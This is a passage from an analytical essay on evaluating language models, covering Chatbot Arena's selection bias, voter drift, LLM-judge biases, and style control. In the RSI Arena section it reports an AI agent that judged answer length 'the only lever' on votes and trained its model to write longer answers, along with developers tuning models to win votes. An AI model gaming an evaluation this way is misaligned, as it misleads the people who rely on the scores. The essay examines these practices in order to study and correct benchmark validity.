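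Arena's estimate of the inflation is more plausible if the variants are identical. Fifty identical variants with 3,000 votes each would give an average inflation of about 14 points by the calculation above, close to Arena's 11. The simulated gain of 100 points depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants differ, and elsewhere in their paper they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena is also right that the two scores for Aya-Vision-8B are consistent with chance, since the 17-point gap between them has a standard error of about 15. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing only the higher score.

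Fresh votes reduce the inflation, but only gradually if the early votes stay in the calculation. A score that is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 1.4 points too high after 30,000.

A larger gain is possible when the variants really differ. A developer who picks the variant with the highest score is selecting for everything that wins votes, including style. That score may still be an accurate measure of what voters like, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes how an experimental version of Llama 4, which gave expressive, emoji-filled answers, took second place on Arena. The version that Meta released to the public didn't answer in that style. Arena now requires developers who openly preview a model there before release to confirm in writing that the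 public will get the same one.

The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, separately from fully open-source models. Together the two groups received 38.6% of the data, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%.

Arena is right that the 112% gain was measured on Arena-Hard rather than on Arena, but a gain on Arena-Hard matters just as much to anyone validating benchmarks. Singh and colleagues trained the same base model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's Arena-Hard win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. This resembles Gulliksen's coaching test, in which only the coached score improves. But practice on real conversations may well make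 a model better at conversation without teaching it new facts, so the flat MMLU score does not rule out a real improvement.

Arena has since become more open about some of its practices. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised the list of retired models from June 2025, and the "preliminary" label followed in September. Arena has not adopted the two recommendations most relevant to selection, which were to ban the withdrawal of scores and to cap the number of private variants. According to its policy, the scoring formula reweights votes to correct for unequal sampling, but this cannot reveal scores that a developer has chosen not to publish.

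### Voters who become harder to please

Voters' standards can also change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

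Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder questions alone don't explain it. Companies might have changed how they ran a model without changing its version, but the rise was still 1.16 points a month among models whose answers stayed about the same length. The rise also didn't come only from new voters replacing old ones, because it was 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. However, a "voter" here is an internet address, so some may be several people.

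This drift had little effect on the order of the models, at least in 2024. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend that year, and the 95% interval for its total change ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. In 2023, the share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points from its May level before partly recovering. That fall is hard to interpret because few people were voting then, and they were voting on a small set of early models.

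The drift may still affect the gap between scores. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and a ranking counts each remaining vote as half a win for each model. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, the stronger model's overall score falls from 61.7% to 59.3%. Its lead shrinks from about 83 rating points to 66, although neither model has changed.

Absolute ratings are less safe than comparisons. A developer who checks a benchmark's grades against human grades from two different years mixes two standards. Chen and colleagues suggest having people keep judging a few unchanged models, so that researchers can estimate the drift and subtract it. To test this, they corrected each model's drift using the drift on other models' pairs, and the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their data end in August 2024, so they cannot be used to check whether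 standards have kept rising since then.

### When one score per model is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model uses a score for each model to predict how often one will beat another, but it underestimates how often the stronger of two closely related models wins. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found the same pattern across 1.8 million Arena votes.

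To measure it, they multiplied the difference between two models' strengths by a number *k*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *b*))).

For unrelated models, *k* is fixed at 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The estimated *k* is 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

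A likely reason is that unrelated models differ in many ways that divide voters, such as tone and layout, which makes individual votes less predictable. Siblings share most of these traits, so a vote between them depends on their few differences, and the better model wins more consistently. Pairs with similar wording and formatting did tend to have more one-sided votes, while similarity of meaning mattered less. Bakshi and colleagues note that they cannot separate this explanation from differences in taste between voters.

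The correction barely changes the leaderboard. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and no model moved by more than 8 points. But the correction matters to a developer checking whether a new version is better than the last one, because the two models' scores understate how often the new version would win. A benchmark that reproduced Arena's scores perfectly would understate it too. Direct votes between related models avoid this problem. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 such votes gave the win rate to within about 3 points, whereas votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many there were.

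The ranking model also assumes that conditions stay the same, so retiring AI models can distort the ranking when conditions change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied between two kinds of task. As voters moved from one kind to the other, removing one model halfway through changed the final order. On Arena, English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a retired model's score partly reflects a mix of questions that people no longer ask. The simulation doesn't show how often retirements have changed the order on Arena.

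### Checking pairwise rankings against known answers

Most of these errors are between 5 and 30 points. They could easily reverse two neighbors on the leaderboard, but are unlikely to reverse two models that are 100 points apart. The most encouraging evidence that pairwise comparisons get the order right comes from questions with known answers.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five such tests: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult academic questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BBH (many reasoning tasks), and SimpleQA (obscure facts). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. An LLM judge then saw two answers without the solution and chose the one it thought more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt turned these choices into Bradley–Terry scores and compared the resulting order with the models'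 actual accuracy.

The table gives the results for the judge gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The last column follows from the Kendall correlations.

| Test | Models | Kendall correlation with accuracy | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 4 of 66 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 4 of 45 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 26 of 351 |
| BBH | 13 | 0.85 | 6 of 78 |
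| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 12 of 55 |

Spearman's correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 on the first four tests, but on SimpleQA about a fifth of the pairs of models were in the wrong order. The judge itself could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions. When it marked single answers as right or wrong instead, 38.2% of pairs were in the wrong order. A judge can therefore sometimes identify the more accurate of two models even when it can't mark their answers reliably.

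OpenAI's stronger model o3 answered 59.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and its comparisons produced a Kendall correlation of 0.82. Microsoft's phi-4 answered 4.5% correctly, and its comparisons reached only 0.16, barely better than a random order. This gap suggests that comparisons from a judge that knows little about the subject are unreliable.

In about 58% of all comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models on these comparisons alone, the average Kendall correlation fell only from 0.80 to 0.68. These comparisons therefore added more than noise or bias, because something else about the answers tended to lead the judge to prefer the more accurate model.

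They traced part of this to a fault they call echo, in which a model repeats itself instead of stopping after its final answer. Less accurate models did this more often. To test whether echo caused the judge's choices, the researchers took 500 pairs of BBH answers without it and added repeated text to one answer in each pair. The judge, o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A contained the repetition and rose to 81% when B did. In the 108 pairs where only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

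Adjusting for length and formatting changed the rankings only slightly, as did adjusting for a judge's preference for models from its own company. Superficial features can evidently influence many individual choices without putting the models in the wrong order, as long as those features tend to accompany accuracy.

### How far this applies to the crowd

Remeli and Hardt asked their judges which answer was correct, whereas Arena asks visitors which answer is better and lets them decide what that means. A judge looking for errors has less reason to reward a neat table than a visitor who may enjoy reading one. The finding that style hardly affected the order of the models may therefore be weak evidence about Arena, whose instructions don't discourage voting on style.

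People also differ from LLM judges in what they know and how carefully they check. Someone asking about their own code or their own town may be better than any model at spotting a mistake. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they are in a similar position to the weak judges on SimpleQA. Some biases are stronger in the judges. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A crowd could therefore do either better or worse than the judges did.

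The choice of models made the task easier. Remeli and Hardt removed models until every remaining pair differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. This filter had little effect where they tested it. Without it, the number of models on GSM8K rose from 27 to 41, and the Kendall correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.82. The wide range of ability probably helped more. Their initial list for the other four tests ran from Qwen3 0.6B, a model small enough for a phone, to Claude Opus 4. Separating models that far apart is much easier than ordering the top ten on Arena.

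Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models, which is closer to that harder task, and found that Arena's scores matched conventional tests much less well. The crowd may still have been right, because those tests cover only some of what voters care about. But given this weaker match, we should not treat the correlations above 0.9 as an estimate of the crowd's accuracy.

A more direct experiment would show Arena's visitors pairs of answers to questions with known solutions, without telling them to look for errors. The results would still apply only to questions with a single right answer. Remeli and Hardt say that whether pairwise rankings reflect correctness in open-ended tasks is still an open question.

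They also did not test models trained to win comparisons. Echo was useful to the judge because less accurate models repeated themselves more. A developer could train a model to stop cleanly, or to add the headings and bold text that voters like, without making its answers more accurate. These features would then still win votes but would no longer be a sign of a better model.

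## What does agreement with a biased reference show?

Nobody knows how often the crowd ranking puts two models in the wrong order. But if we assume an error rate, we can work out how accurate a benchmark could be, given its level of agreement with the crowd. The range of possible accuracies is usually wide, and the less accurate of two benchmarks can agree more with the crowd.

### Bounds on a benchmark's accuracy

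Suppose the crowd ranking orders 85 of 100 pairs of models correctly. A benchmark that orders 89 of the pairs the same way as the crowd and 11 the opposite way could be anywhere from 74% to 96% accurate. In the best case, all 11 disagreements fall among the crowd's 15 mistakes, so the benchmark corrects 11 mistakes and repeats only 4. In the worst case, all 11 fall among the pairs that the crowd got right, so the benchmark repeats all 15 of the crowd's mistakes and adds 11 of its own.

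The general result takes one more step. Let *e* be the share of pairs that the reference gets wrong and *d* the share on which the benchmark disagrees with it. Let *x* be the share on which the reference is wrong and the benchmark disagrees. A pair has only two possible orders, so the benchmark is right on those *x* pairs. It is wrong on the other *e* − *x* pairs that the reference gets wrong, and on the *d* − *x* pairs where it departs from a correct reference. Its total error is therefore

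*e* + *d* − 2*x*.

Since *x* cannot exceed *e* or *d*, the error is at least |*e* − *d*|. If all the disagreements are on pairs the reference gets right, *x* is 0 and the error is *e* + *d*. The table applies these bounds to a reference that is 85% accurate.

| Agreement with the reference | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 90% |
| 85% | 70% | 100% |
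| 89% | 74% | 96% |
| 95% | 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% |

A perfect benchmark would disagree with the crowd on the 15% of pairs that the crowd gets wrong, so its agreement score would be only 85%. A benchmark tuned to match the crowd perfectly would score 100%, but it would repeat all of the crowd's mistakes and be no more accurate than the crowd. Above 85%, any further increase in agreement raises the lowest accuracy the benchmark could have but lowers the highest.

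The 85% is an assumption, but a realistic one. In Remeli and Hardt's tests, a small LLM judge's comparisons ordered between 78% and 94% of model pairs correctly. The 89% is also realistic, because Arena-Hard and the crowd ordered about 90% of pairs the same way in Li and colleagues' data.

### When shared errors raise agreement

A benchmark's agreement with the crowd differs from its accuracy only on items the crowd gets wrong, where repeating the crowd's mistake counts as agreement and a correct answer counts as disagreement. Agreement therefore overstates accuracy if the benchmark repeats more than half of the crowd's mistakes, and understates it if it repeats fewer than half.

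If the errors are independent, the benchmark is wrong just as often on the crowd's mistakes as on other pairs. Any benchmark better than a coin toss then repeats fewer than half of the crowd's mistakes, so its agreement with the crowd is lower than its accuracy. For example, a 90% accurate benchmark and an 85% accurate crowd would both be right on 76.5% of pairs and both wrong on 1.5%, so they would agree on only 78%. With independent errors, agreement with this crowd could not exceed 85%, so agreement of 89% would be evidence that the benchmark and the crowd make some of the same mistakes.

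In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives similar bounds for medical tests. Obradović also considers the extra assumption that the new test repeats the reference's errors more often than not, called the "tendency to wrongly agree". This is plausible when the two tests use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab. In the 89% example, the assumption lowers the benchmark's highest possible accuracy from 96% to 89%.

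*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a hypothetical example to show how large the effect can be. In the example, 200 of 1,000 people are ill. The reference test detects 100 of the 200 and never flags a healthy person. The new test detects 160 of the 200, so its true sensitivity is 80%.

- If the errors are independent, the new test detects 80 of the 100 patients whom the reference detected, and its sensitivity correctly appears to be 80%. But its specificity appears to be 82% instead of 90%, because it also flags ill people whom the reference missed.
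- If the two tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 96 of the 100 whom the reference detected and only 64 of the 100 whom it missed. Its sensitivity now appears to be 96%.

Real tests err in both directions. *MetaBayesDTA*, a paper on software for combining studies of test accuracy, reanalyzed data on a dementia questionnaire. It estimated that treating the reference tests as perfect made the questionnaire's sensitivity look about 3% too low and its specificity about 11% too low. That estimate assumes the questionnaire and the reference tests err independently, in which case we would expect agreement to understate the questionnaire's accuracy.

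Obradović's example is a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, which researchers had compared with a laboratory PCR test. The antigen test missed 15.4% of the people the PCR test detected. Suppose that the PCR test never gives a false positive but misses 10% of infections. Of 100 infected people, it detects 90, and the antigen test detects about 76 of those. Few people had a positive antigen test and a negative PCR test, so the antigen test could have detected at most about 4 of the other 10. It would therefore have missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections, well above the published 15.4%.

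Collecting the two sets of results separately doesn't make their errors independent. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes three properties of a reference: whether researchers determined it without seeing the new test's data, how accurate it is, and whether it measures the right thing. An expert's reading of an X-ray is a fair reference for software that finds dark patches on X-rays, but not for software meant to find infection. Arena's voters never see a benchmark's results, so the crowd ranking has the first property, but this doesn't ensure that the ranking is accurate or measures the right thing.

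### The same problem with correlations

Designers usually report correlations rather than shares of pairs, but a shared bias affects these too. Suppose that models differ in quality and in style, and that the two are unrelated. We standardize both, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Three measures then combine them as follows:

crowd ranking = 0.8 × quality + 0.5 × style + noise

benchmark 1 = 0.9 × quality + noise

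benchmark 2 = 0.7 × quality + 0.6 × style + noise

The multipliers are called loadings. Each measure has its own independent noise, just enough to bring its variance to 1. Because quality, style and noise are unrelated, only the terms that two measures share contribute to their correlation. The correlation with the crowd is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for benchmark 1 and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.86 for benchmark 2.

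| Benchmark | Correlation with quality | Correlation with style | Correlation with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| A perfect measure of quality | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A pure measure of style | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Benchmark 2 measures quality less well, which lowers its correlation with the crowd by 0.16, but it rewards style, which raises the correlation by 0.30. Anyone choosing between the two benchmarks by agreement with the crowd would pick the worse one. Benchmark 2 even correlates better with the crowd than a perfect measure of quality does.

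The least realistic assumption is that quality and style are unrelated, since better models may also write longer and tidier answers. If the two instead correlate at 0.5, with the same loadings and noise, benchmark 2's correlation with quality rises to 0.84, much closer to benchmark 1's 0.90. Benchmark 2 still correlates more strongly with the crowd than benchmark 1 does, at 0.90 compared with 0.80, so choosing by agreement still picks the worse benchmark.

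There are also bounds that don't depend on how style enters. If the crowd correlates with quality at *r* and with the benchmark at *c*, the benchmark's own correlation with quality lies between

*rc* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *c*²)) and *rc* + √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *c*²)).

With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.95, that is anywhere from 0.57 to 0.95.

### A live case: RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared WildBench, Arena-Hard and 18 other benchmarks with human votes. Ten leading AI models worked as agents, each training its own copy of the same base model, which could predict text but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Each agent had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. Visitors to a research conference and a website then voted between anonymous answers from the ten finished models and, for comparison, NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant built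 from the same base model.

Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had time to read both answers. The ratings use only the 795 of these votes where the models could not search the web. The table shows Spearman correlations across the ten models. The style-controlled figures for WildBench and Arena-Hard can be calculated from the scores and ratings in the paper's appendix.

| Measure | Correlation with plain ratings | Correlation with style-controlled ratings |
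|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Median answer length | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Median progress on 12 capability benchmarks | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The two benchmarks that use an LLM judge to score chat answers matched the votes best, while competition mathematics hardly matched them (0.10 for AIME 2026). But answer length alone matched them nearly as well as Arena-Hard did, although it doesn't measure an answer's content. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

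Some of this preference was probably deserved. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers with a median length of 473 characters, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150. Many of them may have left out what the user needed. Length also doesn't explain all of WildBench's success. If we control for length using the median token counts in the appendix, WildBench and the plain ratings still correlate at about 0.87.

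Similar prompts may have helped WildBench too. Its tasks come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that also supplied most of an optional question bank for voters. The agents' training data also contained 292 of WildBench's 1,022 prompts, though not the reference answers.

The agents' instructions didn't mention safety, and the votes barely predicted it on StrongREJECT. This benchmark measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower scores are safer. The base model scored 16.9, while the models trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. The Grok-trained model still came third of the ten in the plain ratings and second with style control. Across all ten models, the correlation between plain ratings and safety on StrongREJECT was only about 0.08. Results on other safety tests were different. Nine of the ten models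 were more honest than NVIDIA Instruct on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure to lie.

In a second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its model, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. This resembles Gulliksen's coaching test. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in the style-controlled ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Median benchmark progress, measured as a percentage of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, rose by only 2 percentage points. Models that gained more in the ratings did not tend to gain more on the benchmarks (the changes correlated at −0.19).

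The DeepSeek-trained model gained the most in the ratings. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, its style-controlled rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct rose by 172 points, and its benchmark progress rose by 4. In the plain ratings, it went from last to first among the ten. One agent in the study decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more. However, the model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its place even though its median answer shrank from 519 to 305 tokens.

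The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points in the ratings but lost 18 on the benchmarks. The loss was mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs expected. Training on votes had no consistent effect on safety. The MiniMax-trained model became much less safe, with its StrongREJECT score rising from 2.6 to 24.5, while the DeepSeek-trained model became safer, with its score falling from 12.2 to 1.2.

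### What ten models cannot settle

With ten models, a correlation needs to be above about 0.65 or below −0.65 to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The correlations of WildBench, Arena-Hard and answer length with the plain ratings all meet this threshold. But their rough 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.80 to 0.99 for WildBench, 0.47 to 0.96 for Arena-Hard and 0.30 to 0.94 for length, so these data can't show whether Arena-Hard tracks the plain ratings better than answer length does.

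Such figures are unstable. In the second stage, WildBench's correlation with the plain ratings fell from 0.95 to about 0.7. Answer length, based on the appendix's token counts, had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those ratings, largely because the Astra-trained model wrote the shortest answers and still came second. Yet length had more influence on single votes than in the first stage.

For the same reason, the correlation of −0.19 doesn't show that benchmark gains and rating gains are unrelated. Its interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate link in either direction is possible. The finding that eight models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct is also less certain than it sounds. NVIDIA Instruct joined the first round of voting late, and the interval for its rating there ran from 990 to 1,200. Any error in that rating would shift all ten gaps by the same amount.

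The models were also more alike than those on Arena, since all ten came from the same base model and were trained on similar public data. Testing more models, and more varied ones, would narrow the intervals. It would not show how much of WildBench's agreement comes from quality and how much from a shared preference for certain styles, because the study has no separate measure of answer quality.

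### Do LLM judges share the crowd's biases?

Shared errors raise agreement only if LLM judges and voters tend to make the same ones. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six judges with people on 5,000 Arena votes and on 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, which people had graded from 1 to 5. Their statistical model treats a judge's score as

judge's score = *β* × human score + *γ*₁ × feature 1 + *γ*₂ × feature 2 + …

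A positive *γ* means the judge rewards a feature more than people do, and a negative *γ* means it rewards the feature less. The researchers began with 47 features, including length, formatting and creativity. On the Arena votes, three groups of features showed a clear difference.

| Feature | *γ* across the six judges | Who rewards it more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −2.05 to −0.54 | People |
| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 | People |
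| Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 | Judges |

People also rewarded length more than the judges did on BigGen Bench, but bold text made no clear difference there. The judges differed from people in similar ways, which Maia Polo and colleagues attribute to similar training. They found no significant differences on technical questions, although fewer votes made differences harder to detect. All these results are relative to people, so a judge with a negative *γ* for length may still reward long answers, just less than people do.

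Earlier work had found the opposite for length. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with a large set of human preferences. GPT-4's choices usually matched the human ones when people had chosen the longer answer, but matched much less often when people had chosen the shorter one. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 has a stronger bias toward longer answers than people do.

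The two studies used different models and different people, but chance disagreement may also explain part of the conflict between their results. Suppose that a judge and a person each choose the longer answer 65% of the time, independently of each other. The judge will then agree with the person in 65% of the cases where the person chose the longer answer, but in only 35% of the cases where the person chose the shorter one. The judge would appear to favor length more than the person does under Saito and colleagues' method, even though both choose the longer answer equally often.

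Maia Polo and colleagues' method has the reverse weakness. They predicted people's votes from the judge's score and the features of the answers, and their model assumes the judge's score has no random error. If that score is a noisy measure of what people like, length will improve the prediction, and people will seem to value length more than the judge does. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, has the largest gap, which fits this explanation. Noise is a less likely explanation for the result on bold text. Arena's voters like bold text too, so noise should have made the judges seem to reward it less than people do, but they seemed to reward it more.

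Rewriting answers avoids both problems. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and bold text. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On those pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but the result supports Maia Polo and colleagues' finding that judges favor formatting more than people do.

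Soumik found that judge models differ in whether they prefer longer answers. In pairs where one answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the other, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Whether a benchmark shares the crowd's preference for longer answers may therefore depend on which judge it uses.

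LLM judges share some other biases with people, but not all. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research finding that fake references sway both human and LLM judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites evidence that LLM judges mark answers down for expressing uncertainty, whereas people don't. This unshared bias lowers agreement with the crowd and could penalize a model for being honest about what it doesn't know.

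*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human ratings inevitably inherit the raters' biases. The AlignEval benchmark stores one judge's verdicts as its answer key, so it may inherit such biases from that judge.

Agreement can mislead even when the judge is less biased than the crowd. In the example with loadings, the crowd's loading on style was 0.5. A benchmark with loadings of 0.9 on quality and 0.3 on style would correlate with that crowd at 0.87. Benchmark 1 has the same loading on quality but none on style, and its correlation is only 0.72.

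## Can style be removed from the reference by statistical adjustment?

When an LLM judge and a crowd both reward long, formatted answers, one remedy is to estimate how much style contributes to the votes and subtract it. Arena does this with style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. Whether this adjustment removes bias or quality depends on why longer answers win, which isn't recorded in the votes.

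### How style control works

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method in August 2024. For every vote, the software counts four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. It then divides the difference between the two counts by their sum:

*z* = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count).

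When an answer of 520 tokens is compared with one of 500, *z* is 0.02. When an answer of 40 tokens is compared with one of 20, *z* is 0.33, because the same 20-token difference makes the answer twice as long. The software then rescales each *z* so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation across all votes.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the models' strengths, *a* − *b*. Style control adds the four rescaled differences, each multiplied by a coefficient *γ*:

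P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *a* − *b* + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄.

The software estimates the strengths and coefficients together by finding the values that make the recorded votes most likely. The same four coefficients apply to every model. If two answers don't differ in style, every *z* is 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. A model's adjusted strength therefore predicts how it would do against answers as long and as heavily formatted as its own.

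Suppose A and B meet 200 times. In 100 of these contests their answers are equally long, and each model wins 50. In the other 100, A's answer is longer by one standard deviation, and A wins 56. A wins 53% of the votes overall, which would normally put it 21 points ahead. Style control instead gives length a coefficient of 0.24 and rates the two models equal.

Huang and colleagues report that Arena's coefficient for length in 2024 was 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answer therefore had 1.28 times the odds of winning, an advantage of 43 points on Arena's scale. The coefficients for headers, list items and bold text were worth only 3 to 5 points each.

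In the 2024 ranking, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. The style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues had already published a similar correction, but for a benchmark rather than for the crowd. They wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression predicts the judge's verdict from

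*s* = difference in strength + *φ* × tanh(*d*) + instruction term,

where *d* is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The function tanh levels off as *d* grows, so each further increase in length counts for less. The instruction term allows for a baseline that is better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to 0 and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

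Unlike style control, this method does not adjust for formatting. It also estimates a separate *φ* for each model, whereas style control assumes that length helps every model equally.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The uncorrected win rate of their baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, was 22.9% with concise answers and 64.3% with detailed ones. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still scored lower, perhaps because some of them left out useful information.

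Models that gave short answers gained the most. One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, and many open models fell. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The correction also raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but the *p*-value for the improvement was 0.07, and in Liu and colleagues' comparison of 23 models the length-controlled version correlated slightly less well with Arena than the uncorrected one. The 2024 reference was also Arena's unadjusted ranking, which itself rewarded length, so a better match with it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had overvalued length compared with the voters, not that the correction had isolated quality.

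### Adjusting both rankings

In the Arena-Hard paper, Li and colleagues applied style control to both the benchmark and the crowd ranking. The table shows how closely Arena-Hard matched Arena's votes on hard English prompts with and without style control.

| Crowd ranking | Arena-Hard | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 98.6% | 0.967 |
| Style-controlled | Plain | 94.4% | 0.949 |
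| Style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 0.986 |

Li and colleagues made the 98.6% in the last row their headline result and took it to show that the benchmark still matches human preference once style is set aside. Adjusting the benchmark as well as the crowd ranking cut the number of model pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from about 14 out of 190, in the middle row, to 6. But agreement was already 98.6% before either ranking was adjusted. It fell when they adjusted only the crowd ranking, as we would expect if a shared taste for style had been contributing to it. The recovery in the last row shows that the judge and the crowd agree on something besides length and markdown formatting, but that could include other kinds of style.

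Li and colleagues also tried to raise a model's score by changing its instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Extra instruction | Plain score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Avoid markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

They conclude that developers cannot game the adjusted scores through length or markdown. Asking for more detail no longer raises the score, but the version with markdown scores 5 points below the version without it. If the instructions changed only the style, and the adjustment removed exactly the effect of style, all five adjusted scores would be about the same. The adjustment seems to have subtracted more than the formatting had added, although the instruction to use markdown may also have made the content worse.

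### Why do longer answers win?

Style control treats the link between length and votes as the effect of length. There are at least three ways such a link can arise:

- **Length causes the vote.** Someone asks for the capital of Australia. Both answers give Canberra, but one adds four sentences of history that the user doesn't need, and the voter picks it because it looks more thorough.
- **Better content causes the length.** Someone asks which common drugs interact with a medicine. One answer lists two and the other lists all five. The voter picks the complete list for its content, which happens to take more words.
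- **Something else causes both.** Someone asks a probability puzzle, and one model works through it step by step. The working makes the answer longer and also makes the result more likely to be right. The voter may look only at the result.

If style isn't part of the target, the adjustment is right in the Canberra case. In the other two cases, it penalizes a model for being complete or correct.

Suppose models A and B give equally long answers to half of the questions and split those votes evenly. On the other half, A's answers are longer and win 75% of the time. A wins 62.5% of votes overall, a lead of 89 Elo points. Style control attributes the entire lead to length and rates the models equal. That is correct if A padded its longer answers, but wrong if they were more complete or more often right. The votes look the same in each case, so more votes of the same kind would not show which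 explanation is right.

The regression can also underestimate how much voters like length itself. This happens if weak models ramble, because longer answers are then worse on average. In Remeli and Hardt's tests, less accurate models tended to repeat themselves.

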